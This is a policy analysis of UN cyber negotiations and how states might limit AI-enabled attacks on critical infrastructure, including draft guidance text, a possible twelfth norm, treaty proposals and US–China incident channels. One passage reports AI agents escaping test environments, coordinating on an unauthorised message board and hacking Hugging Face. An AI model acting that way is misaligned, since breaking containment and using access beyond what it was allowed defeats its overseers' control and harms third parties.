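The two groups meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the security group's discussion of emerging ICT threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other group, which covers the basic skills and institutions states need to protect such infrastructure and carry out the framework. UNIDIR notes that Nicaragua and Venezuela, among others, thought all states should have elected or expressly approved these four, instead of leaving the choice to the chair.

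López proposed the topics at the end of August, asked for a pool of experts in September, and circulated guiding questions for both groups in a letter of 16 November. Delegations can normally raise topics that the guiding questions don't cover. But a government that wants to talk about AI should still tie its remarks to the questions, because the co-facilitators will be looking for common ground on them when they report back.

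The security group's topic suits a limit on AI-enabled attacks on essential services very well, because it covers both those services and the technology that has made them more vulnerable. It suits a limit on releasing models less well, because such a limit would affect far more than infrastructure. A limit on capability would probably take the group into a debate on AI governance that several states want to avoid.

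Governments have already said what they want from this meeting. The African Union wants AI among the security group's priorities, along with critical infrastructure and international law. Egypt, speaking as a state and not as co-facilitator, wants delegates to analyse real cases from every side, with experts whom delegations have accepted. That format would suit the case of an AI agent that disables a hospital by mistake while spying on another target. Delegates could discuss whether norm (f) covers the accident, and what a careful state would have done to prevent it, without having to propose a new norm.

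It is still unclear who may take part in the groups' meetings. EU Cyber Direct reports that some delegations think the groups' informal status lets them invite experts who could not get into the plenary. Others want the same rules as in the plenary, and regard expert briefings as optional rather than a regular part of the meetings. The practice that develops now will probably last until the 2030 review. If a single state can keep out an expert on AI-enabled attacks, the group will have to rely on governments' own specialists, and most countries have few or none.

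A realistic result would be a summary that mentions AI and recommends more work on how the infrastructure norms apply to it. The 2027 plenary could use the summary or ignore it.

### Which AI proposals could pass

The table shows how eight proposals are likely to fare in the next plenary or two. The judgements are based on governments' public statements, and governments can change their delegates' instructions after an election or a serious attack.

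| Proposal | Likely outcome | Likely source of objections |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger description of AI-enabled threats | Passes | Few, if it also mentions AI's benefits |
| A statement that the existing norms apply when AI carries out the attack | Could pass | States that want something in return |
| AI examples in the voluntary checklist | Uncertain | Cuba and Iran, perhaps Russia |
| A twelfth norm against AI-enabled attacks on essential services | Blocked for now | The United States |
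| A norm requiring human authorisation for serious effects | Blocked for now | The United States, perhaps other military powers |
| A global system for testing AI models | Blocked | The United States, and states worried about duplication |
| Limits on releasing models | Blocked | The United States, perhaps developing countries |
| A treaty | Blocked | The United States and most of its allies |

**The statement on existing norms** has the best chance of passing of the proposals that would make any difference. It adds no new norms, so the United States could accept it as implementation of the existing ones. It keeps the norms neutral between technologies, which should satisfy Brazil and Israel, and it gives France roughly what it asked for. China and Russia might say it is too little, but they would have trouble explaining why the norms should not cover an attack by an AI agent. The risk is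 that Russia or Iran could agree to the statement only if the report also recorded support for a treaty. The United States might then give up the statement to keep that support out of the report.

Adding AI to the checklist is harder than it looks. The EU, the Pacific states, Costa Rica, South Africa, Brazil and Italy all spoke in favour of the checklist in July. But Cuba and Iran opposed it in the previous group, partly because a better checklist makes it easier to argue that voluntary norms are enough. They would have to drop that objection before anyone could add a line about supervising AI agents.

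A twelfth norm would face the American view that there are no gaps to fill. Its supporters could point to a real gap, because the word "intentionally" in norm (f) leaves out much of what a badly supervised agent might do. They would still have to persuade the EU, Britain and Japan, which have their own reasons to keep the list closed. Western opposition might soften if the proposal came from a mixed group, such as Brazil, South Africa, Morocco and one or two European states, and if its sponsors promised not to support any other additions. Russia and Iran would then have less reason to help it pass.

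States have not seriously discussed a requirement for human authorisation, and none of the national proposals in Kastelic's list contains one. Governments with large cyber forces would hesitate to discuss how they approve operations. They might accept the requirement more easily as an example of how to carry out the 2021 guidance than as a norm.

The Global Mechanism is currently the wrong forum for limits on models and companies. The United States would not let 193 governments set a test for American products, especially one proposed by China. Developing countries might also object to a limit on model releases, since they wanted the 2025 report to protect their access to technology.

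Supporters of a blocked proposal could take it to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Russia won such a vote in 2018 to create its open-ended working group. A resolution against AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids could probably win a similar majority, and the vote would publicly record each government's position. But the states that voted against it would feel free to ignore it, and they might include some with the most capable AI models.

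## Which form the limit could take and how its text could read

A government that wants UN language on AI-enabled cyberattacks could ask for anything from one sentence in a report to a treaty. Most of these forms require consensus. In the Global Mechanism, any one of the 193 members can block a sentence about threats, just as it can block a twelfth norm. Members will usually let a harmless sentence through and fight over one that might restrict them.

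| Form | What states commit to | Whose agreement it needs | Closest precedent | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on threats | Nothing; they describe a danger | All members | The 2025 paragraph on AI | About a year, since the working group revised its list of threats annually |
| Action in the voluntary checklist | Nothing; it suggests a step | All members | The checklist itself | Requested in 2023 and still unfinished |
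| Guidance under norm (f) | Being guided by a fuller reading of the norm | All members | The 2021 guidance | About two and a half years |
| Twelfth norm | Being guided by a new standard | All members | The eleven norms | About a year of talks, four years after experts first called for them |
| Treaty | A legal obligation | Each state that ratifies it | The UN Cybercrime Convention | Five years to adoption, then ratification |

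### A sentence on threats or a line in the checklist

States signal their level of concern in UN reports through their choice of verb. In the 2025 report, they "expressed serious concern" about attacks on critical infrastructure but only "noted" that AI models had made malicious activity easier. They did not mention AI agents that carry out an attack by themselves. A proponent could ask the next plenary to express serious concern about such agents, particularly when they threaten essential services. Drafters of later texts could then cite an agreed description of the problem, though it would not oblige governments to act.

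Writing the limit as an action in the Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions would go slightly further. The last working group's chair drafted the checklist, and the version annexed to a 2024 United Nations report lists actions for governments under each norm. The three under norm (f) are for a government to decide which of its infrastructure is critical, put its own cyber operations under review and oversight, and cooperate with others on infrastructure that serves several countries. AI does not appear in the checklist.

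Almost every box has a footnote to a text that states had already agreed, usually the 2021 guidance, because states had asked the chair to take account of "previous agreements". An AI item would have little agreed text to cite. The chair did include some newer ideas under the heading "Suggestion for additional actions", mostly to recommend the global directory of contacts, and a line on supervising AI agents could go there. But it would be an odd fit, because the checklist is a tool for building capacity, and the governments most able to black out a foreign city need it least.

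Even before anyone tried to add AI to the checklist, the working group had removed it from the 2025 final report. Many delegations were disappointed, Digital Watch reports. The report kept only a reference to the 2024 version, among proposals with "varying levels of support", and the plan to finish the checklist in the Global Mechanism.

In July 2026 most delegations that mentioned the checklist still wanted to finish it, but not all had the same plans for it. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the Netherlands wanted to make it the basis for voluntary reports by governments on their own conduct. Israel wanted to revise it cautiously and redraft it where necessary. Iran insisted that work on it proceed alongside a structured process for writing new norms, and asked the chair to compile states' earlier proposals into a single draft. Iran's other priorities, which include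 cross-border data flows and the use of technology for sanctions, could therefore delay an AI item.

### How the 2021 guidance enlarged the norms

The most useful precedent is the 2021 guidance, because it gave the norms more content without changing a word of them.

Norm (f) protects critical infrastructure but does not name any sector. In its March 2021 United Nations report, the first working group, which was open to every member state, agreed that Covid-19 had "accentuated the importance of protecting healthcare infrastructure". Two months later, the 25 experts included medical facilities in their explanation of norm (f), along with a longer list of sectors. A government accused of attacking a hospital can still dispute intent or legality, but it would have much more trouble arguing that the norm does not cover hospitals.

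Guidance can also narrow a norm. In explaining norm (c), on attacks from a state's territory, the experts wrote that states are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. Governments that dislike a proposal on AI could ask for similar reassurances, such as a statement that it does not affect military research, and enough of these would leave little of the proposal.

The experts had some advantages that a proponent would lack today. They could negotiate in relative privacy, and the pandemic had made hospitals an easy choice, since no government wanted to be seen defending attacks on them. New guidance would now need every member's consent, but this is possible. In 2025, states added to the explanation of norm (i) in much the same way when they recorded text on commercial hacking tools under it, although they called the text only a proposal.

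There is also some demand for more guidance. Kastelic lists Australia and the United States among the states that wanted to expand the guidance on norms (f), (g) and (h) in the last working group. The American request dates from the previous administration, but it may make it harder for Washington to reject the method of adding guidance to existing norms. At a meeting in July 2026, Vanuatu tried a similar approach, inviting states to affirm that the existing norms cover the systems that warn people of natural disasters and coordinate relief. It told the same meeting that it wanted "observance, not expansion", and evidently considered its proposal consistent with that. A proponent of AI guidance could likewise present it as a way to observe the existing norms.

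### The case for a treaty, and the text on the table

Russia has pressed for something much stronger, a universal binding instrument. In a March statement to the last working group, Russia (2024) called such an instrument the only way to ensure that states use ICTs peacefully, and offered its own concept for a convention as a prototype. Russia raised binding agreements again at the July 2026 plenary, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for information security. NAIIS itself considers progress towards such agreements the Global Mechanism's most important function.

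A victim state could claim reparation and take countermeasures over a broken treaty, but not over a broken voluntary norm. A treaty could also avoid some disputes about existing law. If its parties had agreed that an official must approve any AI operation against a foreign power grid, an unapproved operation would be unlawful even if they still disagreed about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of international law.

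Another argument for a treaty is domestic. Many governments need their parliament's consent to ratify a treaty, and may have to change national law to carry it out. A military lawyer who objects to a planned operation has a stronger case if they can cite a legal obligation rather than a UN recommendation. Cuba also wants a treaty to provide for permanent monitoring, which the voluntary norms lack.

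Ukraine's delegate replied that the UN Charter is legally binding and that this has not prevented Russia from breaching it. Israel argued that negotiating a treaty without broad agreement on key concepts would waste the diplomatic capital governments had invested in the forum. Portugal added that states had designed the Global Mechanism to focus on carrying out existing commitments.

This reply is persuasive about Russia, but its argument is rather too broad. Russia's violations have not made Ukraine want to abolish the Charter, which it invokes partly because it is binding. A government that ignores both the Charter and the voluntary norms is unlikely to follow new guidance either, so poor compliance is a reason to expect less of every form in the table, not only of a treaty.

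The proposed text is a better reason for doubt. Russia and four other states sent it to the Secretary-General with the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023). Russia's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* is nine pages of principles for a future treaty and does not mention AI. Its clause on critical infrastructure closely follows norm (f), including the condition that the activity must contradict a state's obligations under international law. A treaty with that clause might give victims a new way to settle disputes, but it would ban only attacks that international law already forbids.

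Two other passages bear on AI. Under one, states would set up mechanisms to prevent attacks from their territory or infrastructure. This goes beyond norm (c), which applies only to what a state knowingly allows, and could become a reason to regulate companies that host AI models. The other passage lists freely accessible tools for computer attacks, and instructions for using them, as a threat. Some open-weight models might fit that description, and so would much of what security researchers publish. But the section on states' duties has no matching rule on releasing such tools, so the concept does not limit their release.

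The concept would also make it riskier to accuse an attacker. It declares unsubstantiated accusations inadmissible, especially when sanctions follow, but does not specify who would decide whether an accusation was substantiated, and it leaves the details of verification to the negotiations. Because evidence of AI-enabled attacks may be scarce, this could protect the attacker more than the victim.

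Western critics worry more about governments controlling the internet at home. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the concept's references to "de-anonymization", meaning ways to identify people online, as an attempt to legitimise surveillance and the suppression of dissent. It also criticises the concept for not mentioning international human rights law. The updated text does mention privacy and free expression, but it would let states restrict expression to protect public order or morals. It also treats information that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a security threat. A democratic government would find that hard to accept, even to get a rule on power grids.

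The Cybercrime Convention shows how long a treaty can take even when governments broadly agree on whom they want to stop. The General Assembly voted to begin work on it in December 2019, over the opposition of most Western states, and adopted it in December 2024. Russia (2024), which had started the project, was still reserving its position on the whole text in July 2024, after a dispute involving one of its delegates. A treaty restricting armed forces and intelligence agencies would presumably take longer, and the states with the best AI models could decline to join. Proponents of an AI limit would do better to start with a voluntary text. This would not rule out a treaty later, since the 2025 report leaves room for further binding obligations "if appropriate".

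### A draft of the guidance

The text below is an illustration, and no state has proposed it. It would go under norm (f), after the 2021 sentence that encourages states to review and oversee operations affecting other countries' infrastructure. It applies the idea of human authorisation to AI.

An illustrative first draft could read: "States should ensure that no AI system carries out an ICT operation capable of disrupting critical infrastructure in another State unless a responsible official has authorised that operation in advance. The authorisation should specify the targets, the permitted effects and the circumstances in which the system has to stop. States should keep records of who gave each authorisation."

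| Phrase | Main loophole | Can outsiders check it? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should ensure" | None to speak of | No | It demands a result, where guidance mostly encourages |
| "no AI system" | A government can call its system ordinary automation | Rarely | It singles out one technology |
| "capable of disrupting" | A government can deny that access amounts to capability | Sometimes, from code left behind | It covers pre-positioning and some spying |
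| "critical infrastructure in another State" | Many undersea cables lie outside any state's territory | Yes, if the victim has published a list | The attacker may not know what is on the list |
| "a responsible official has authorised" | One signature could cover a year of operations | No | It seems to permit any attack that an official approves |
| "targets", "effects" and when to "stop" | The limits can be vague | No | It interferes with military planning |
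| "keep records" | The records stay secret | Only if the state releases them | Others may demand to see them |

The phrase "capable of disrupting" is the most valuable part of the draft. An AI agent hidden in a foreign grid may be able to cut the power whether or not anyone intends it to, so under this wording an official would have to approve the agent before anyone planted it. The phrase is also the part least likely to be accepted, because governments that already hide access in one another's power systems would see that it covers what they do and block it.

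The wording "No AI system" is a drafting mistake because, read literally, it makes each government responsible for every AI system in the world, including those that criminals run. The 2021 sentence avoids this by referring to activities that a state conducts or supports. That wording also covers contractors and hackers working for the government.

The draft may also seem to approve of attacks as long as someone authorizes them. When the 2021 experts recalled the principles of the law of war, they added that doing so "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". A drafter can borrow that wording to address this problem, since Russia and China have already accepted it.

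> **Illustration, revised.** As part of their review and oversight, States are encouraged to require advance authorisation by an accountable official for ICT activities that they conduct or support and that may impact the critical infrastructure or essential public services of another State, including activities that use AI. The authorisation should set limits on targets and effects. This guidance does not legitimise or encourage such activities.

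Most of this vocabulary comes from the 2021 report, which the General Assembly welcomed by consensus, so an opponent would mainly be objecting to the requirement for authorisation. The reference to essential public services covers a seabed cable if cutting it would take a country's hospitals or banks offline. Because the text applies to any operation, with or without AI, a victim would not have to prove that AI carried it out.

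The revision has several drawbacks. AI now appears only as an example, so campaigners could hardly call the text a red line on AI. "May impact" is less clear than "capable of disrupting", and a government could claim that hidden access has no impact until somebody uses it. The revision drops the instruction to specify when a system has to stop, which was the most important safeguard for an agent running for hours without supervision. It also drops the request for records, without which even an honest government might be unable to find out, after an accident, whether anyone had approved the operation. "Encouraged" is also much weaker than "should ensure".

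The limit would still set an expectation that an identifiable person will decide before a state puts another country's essential services at risk. This would be a modest gain over the 2021 text, which contains no such expectation.

A government that prefers the first draft could publish that stronger wording as its own interpretation of norm (f). Colombia invited states in July to publish their interpretations of particular norms, and no other government could block a state from doing so. If a dozen states published the stronger wording, ideally including a serious cyber power, the sponsors of new guidance could start negotiating from it.

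### What a twelfth norm would add

A norm would have to make sense without norm (f) behind it, so it needs a prohibition as well as a rule about supervision.

An illustrative twelfth norm could read: "A State should not use AI systems to disrupt essential public services in another State, or knowingly support others in doing so. It should keep the AI systems it uses in ICT operations under the authority of accountable officials."

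The norm would be no more binding than the guidance. Its advantages would be what it could include and how many people would notice it.

Guidance only explains an existing norm, so it has to keep that norm's conditions. The draft norm drops the requirements that the attack break international law and that the damage be intentional. Governments could still cite the general caveat that norms do not prohibit lawful action. But if a state's AI agent disabled a hospital by mistake while spying, the victim could accuse the state of failing to keep the agent under proper authority, without having to show that anyone meant to harm patients.

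A norm is also much harder to overlook than guidance. In the July debate, many delegations cited norms (f), (g) and (h) by letter and explained how they protected their own infrastructure. None explained how they reviewed their own operations against other countries' infrastructure, although the guidance has recommended such reviews since 2021. A norm (l) would have its own page in the checklist and probably its own question in national surveys, which governments would find awkward to leave unanswered.

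This form would be much harder to negotiate. In December 2021, China proposed that states oppose cyber activities that impair other countries' critical infrastructure, with no condition about international law. The proposal did not get consensus, and China was still asking for something similar in July 2026, along with new norms on AI. According to Digital Watch, China was the only delegation at the forum's organisational session in March to say that developing the framework mattered as much as carrying it out.

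A twelfth norm written specifically for AI could weaken norm (f). A government accused under norm (f) might argue that it had never covered AI, since otherwise nobody would have needed another norm. The sponsors could prevent this by adding "without prejudice to norm (f)" to the new text. They would have less protection if the proposal failed, because an accused government could then claim that states had considered restricting AI-enabled attacks and decided against it. It would be safer to get all members to confirm that the existing norms apply to AI before anyone proposes a new one.

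## What other forums offer and what they could copy

A government whose proposal on AI-enabled cyberattacks stalls in the Global Mechanism could take it to another forum. Many governments now want to discuss AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September mentioned it, while only five delegations had done so four years earlier. But most of the other forums can only discuss a limit on such attacks, and in the Security Council, the UN body with the strongest powers, at least two members would probably veto one.

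### Five forums compared

| Forum | Who is in the room | Are AI developers within reach? | How it decides | Speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism | All 193 member states | Only through their governments | Consensus | One plenary a year | None |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Yes, since most leading developers are American or Chinese | Both sides agree | Weeks, if both leaders want a deal | Sanctions, export controls, retaliation |
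| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Member states, companies and researchers | They attend, but it can't bind them | The co-chairs write a summary | One meeting a year | None |
| UN work on military AI | Member states, with views from others | Mainly as suppliers to armed forces | Votes in the General Assembly | About one resolution a year | None |
| Security Council | 15 member states | As invited speakers, or through orders to their governments | Nine votes and no veto | Days in a crisis | Binding orders and sanctions |

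Only the Security Council and the US–China talks have any means of enforcement, and any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement by the Council. That makes a deal between the US and China attractive, and the two countries have made one about hacking before.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, three months before the General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge restricted the purpose of spying but not its methods, so both countries remained free to steal military and diplomatic secrets. The two governments also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent cases.

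Obama had prepared for this in April by signing an order that let the US Treasury freeze the assets of foreign companies that profited from such theft. In late August, American newspapers reported that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies, which would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. The two sides agreed on a text within weeks, and the United States held back the sanctions.

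FireEye, an American security company, tried to measure the pledge's effect. In June 2016 it published a study of 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interest. Intrusions had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

The thefts never stopped completely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later, US prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens over a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China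 had less to lose by antagonizing the United States.

People still disagree about why the thefts fell. Supporters of the pledge credit the threat of sanctions. FireEye gave weight to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces as well as to American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese hacking. Another explanation is that the work passed from military units to China's Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. If so, part of the fall came from fewer thefts being detected. The timing suggests more than one cause. A promise made in September 2015 can't explain a decline in 2014, but the US indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 might. The threat of sanctions may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards.

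Even on an ungenerous reading, the pledge produced a measured change that people can debate, while nobody can point to one from norm (f). The principle also spread quickly, and leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed it that November.

A pledge on AI-enabled attacks would be harder to get than the 2015 pledge. The United States maintained that it didn't steal secrets for its companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing in 2015. A promise to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids would require both countries to give up something they value, and each would suspect the other of keeping its hidden access. Each government would also have to threaten to punish the other, which is less credible than one government threatening another just before a state visit.

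### What experts have proposed for Washington and Beijing

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have nevertheless proposed something close to human authorisation for the United States and China. Both took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *The Jerusalem Post* carried a Reuters report on their recommendations, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in September 2026.

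Sisson argues that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Norm (f) covers many of the same targets, but Sisson's rule would apply whether or not the attack was lawful.

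Sisson's rule depends heavily on the word "initiate". An officer who started an AI agent and let it pick its own targets would arguably have complied. Jiang partly addresses this problem by asking for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long a definition can take. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than ten years of discussion in Geneva under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons. In 2025 most states there accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed about what it meant in law. Austria and Pakistan thought the law of war already required such control, while the United States called it useful guidance. India and Israel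 worried that it might apply to design and deployment as well as use. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported that governments had agreed to start developing rules and had two years to draft them, but had not decided whether they would be binding.

Drafters of cyber guidance could immediately adopt a principle that participants in those talks agreed by consensus in 2019: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". States that argue against human authorisation for cyberattacks would have to explain why a program that shuts down a hospital should need less human responsibility than a missile.

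### The channel for AI incidents

Jiang also proposed a military hotline. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The two governments agreed to something similar later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they will set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree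 to open AI incident reporting channel*.

The announcements leave most practical questions open. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American one refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident or names the office that would answer the hotline. A hotline also works only if officials are willing to answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

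Still, the channel addresses a danger that the UN norms hardly touch. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation takes this account from the UN's scientific panel on AI. No government had ordered the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have had little time to decide whether the attack was an American operation, and OpenAI would probably have known more about it than the White House. The channel will therefore be of limited use unless companies have to report such incidents quickly to their own governments.

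A bilateral deal also protects only two countries. Poland, Ukraine and Britain have blamed Russia or Iran for attacks on their power systems, or suspected them of involvement, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind either government.

### The Security Council

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI only in July 2023, arranged by Britain, and its second in December 2024, arranged by the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

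Developers did take part in this meeting, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the heads of three companies wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, along with systems for verifying them. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This was presumably easier to suggest than a ban on cyberattacks, because a treaty has outlawed biological weapons since the 1970s and many governments have their own hacking units.

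The Security Council has occasionally made rules that bind every state. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it required them to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle also require every state to regulate the release of dangerous AI agents.

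Two of the Security Council's permanent members have already more or less refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the September meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), but its support can't overcome an American or Russian veto.

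After a serious attack, the Council could still be a place where the accused government has to answer in public. The victim can ask for an emergency meeting, where ambassadors usually feel obliged to say something.

### The Global Dialogue and the talks on military AI

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Companies and researchers take part, so a government that wants to limit the release of models can make its case to those who would have to comply. Participants don't negotiate a text, so they can speak more frankly, but the meetings produce fewer concrete results.

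The General Assembly confined the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so a release limit for commercial models would fit there, but a ban on attacks by states largely would not. The scientific panel that the Assembly created alongside the Dialogue may prove more useful. Most countries can't test an advanced model themselves, but they could cite the panel's findings on what models can do without trusting an American company or a British agency.

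A separate set of talks covers military uses of AI. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked states and outside groups in resolution 79/239 for their views on military AI, to inform a report by the Secretary-General (Afina and Paoli, 2025). The report came out in 2025, and informal exchanges followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), these exchanges could be the start of a single, more permanent forum, though the great powers probably do not want to write norms together.

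Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025, is broader than the cyber norms in one important way. It reaffirms international law throughout the life cycle of military AI, including design, testing, sale and procurement (Argüello, 2026). A cyber command that applied this would examine an AI agent before buying it. UNIDIR has also written a voluntary guideline for companies that build such systems, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Developers, at least those that sell to armed forces, are therefore somewhat easier to reach in the military AI process than in the Global Mechanism.

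A limit on military AI could miss some of the most active state hackers in the world unless states defined "military" by the kind of operation rather than by who carries it out. Neither Russia's FSB, the security service that the EU and Britain blame for the Polish attacks, nor China's Ministry of State Security is part of the armed forces.

### The norms as a model

Governments could use the cyber norms as a pattern for a separate agreement on AI instead of adding AI to the norms themselves. UNIDIR took up this idea in September 2026 in *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which looks for lessons from ICT security that future talks on military AI could use, and highlights convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

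AI is an unpromising subject for norms. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe the existing initiatives as a "crowded landscape". The obstacles they identify include the difficulty of controlling what goes into AI systems and of telling which uses are military, the variety of people who make the systems, and the belief that AI will be decisive. Much of this is also true of hacking tools. The cyber norms largely avoided these problems by regulating what states do and placing few limits on what they possess. This helps explain which features of the cyber norms would work for AI.

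**Technology-neutral wording** works well for limits on use. Nobody had to rewrite norm (f) when AI models became able to break into networks. By contrast, delegates in the autonomous-weapons talks have argued at length over whether a system must "identify" its target, or only select and engage it, to count as autonomous. Bruun and colleagues trace such arguments to governments' interest in how many weapons a future agreement would cover. A rule about harm to hospitals avoids most of these arguments. But neutral wording can't express limits on capabilities or release, because these restrict the technology itself and need a definition of which models they cover.

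The value of **voluntary status** is less clear. It allowed governments that distrust one another to agree on a text, but Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) finds that frameworks such as the UN norms fall short on clarity, practical guidance and enforcement. Making the norms binding would not by itself supply the guidance. The 2015 pledge was also voluntary, and for a time it apparently did better than the norms because the United States had prepared a penalty and China believed it would be used. Anyone who copies the norms for AI should worry less about their legal status than about who would be willing to punish a breach.

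A voluntary rule for AI developers needs a national law behind it sooner than a rule for states does. A government that breaks a promise at the UN may lose some standing with other governments, but a developer under commercial pressure can change its own policy and say that circumstances have changed.

**Confidence-building measures** are the feature most worth copying. At the Security Council in September, Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, all asked for a system for reporting AI incidents. Bengio also wanted a common definition of an incident. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full "agent traces", the records of what an AI agent did. None of this requires governments to agree on whether existing law is adequate or who is to blame.

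The UN's directory of contacts could be a starting point, with some changes. It lists government offices, but the first person to know about a runaway agent will often work for the company that built it. Its 24-hour test is also too slow for AI agents. A request for help would need to include enough of the agent's trace for the other side to recognise the same agent on its own systems.

### Gradual guidance and the difference in pace

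Guidance on the norms has grown more detailed while their wording has stayed the same, and this has suited subjects that change slowly. ASEAN (2025) published its checklist, which has a separate chapter on each norm, ten years after the norms appeared and seven years after its members first subscribed to them. The delay mattered little for the chapter on protecting critical infrastructure, because a government that had not decided by 2015 which of its systems were critical still needed to do so in 2025.

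Guidance on what AI models may be able to do would go out of date between the Global Mechanism's plenaries. Between April and December 2026, models advanced from the British AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network to its hardest one. The Global Mechanism held one plenary in that period and will not hold another until 2027.

The legal discussion has moved even more slowly. Khotcholava points out that most states have not published their own position on how international law applies in cyberspace, thirteen years after experts agreed that it does. According to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026), even the 2025 final report, which followed 21 years of negotiations, added little that was new.

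This comparison is slightly unfair to the diplomats, since a limit on use doesn't go out of date as models improve. But the slow pace rules out technical thresholds in a document that needs the consent of 193 governments.

States have dealt with this problem elsewhere by separating the rule from the numbers. Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on chemicals already listed with a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty. An agreement on AI could similarly require developers to test models for dangerous cyber skills before release, and let a technical body revise the tests every few months. The Global Mechanism has no such body, and its members would probably argue for years about who should sit on one.

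### Which limit suits which forum

The Global Mechanism is the best forum for a ban on AI-enabled attacks on essential services. All states take part in it, which matters because almost any of them could be a victim, and no other UN forum has as much agreed language on the subject. The first step would be a statement that the existing norms apply when AI carries out the attack.

A requirement for human authorisation might have a better chance if the United States and China agreed to it first. Nuclear command systems would be a natural next step after their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, because neither government wants a malfunctioning agent to be mistaken for the start of a war. Agreeing on power grids would be harder. If the two governments agreed, others could adopt the wording, as the G20 did in 2015, and the Mechanism could later include it in its guidance. Meanwhile, participants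 in the talks on military AI could work out how armed forces should test and approve an agent before using it.

A release limit still suits a smaller group like the Pall Mall Process, and the Global Dialogue would be a good place to explain the limit to countries that fear losing access to the technology.

No forum is an obvious place to set capability limits. The United States would block them in the Council and the Mechanism, and the Dialogue can't adopt them. Shared tests between the American and Chinese governments are perhaps the most anyone can hope for now, since each government would want to know whether a model could attack its networks.

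If the limit is split across forums in this way, a government that dislikes a proposal can always say that another forum is dealing with it, and small delegations can't follow five sets of talks. Proponents would need to give each forum a different task and be able to explain it.

### What the shared chair makes possible

The Global Mechanism and the Global Dialogue share a chair, Egriselda López, which gives them a useful link. EU Cyber Direct suggests they could also share a pool of technical experts, refer to each other's agendas where cyber and AI risks overlap, and treat training for poorer countries as a single problem. It expects the two to have little contact unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to connect them.

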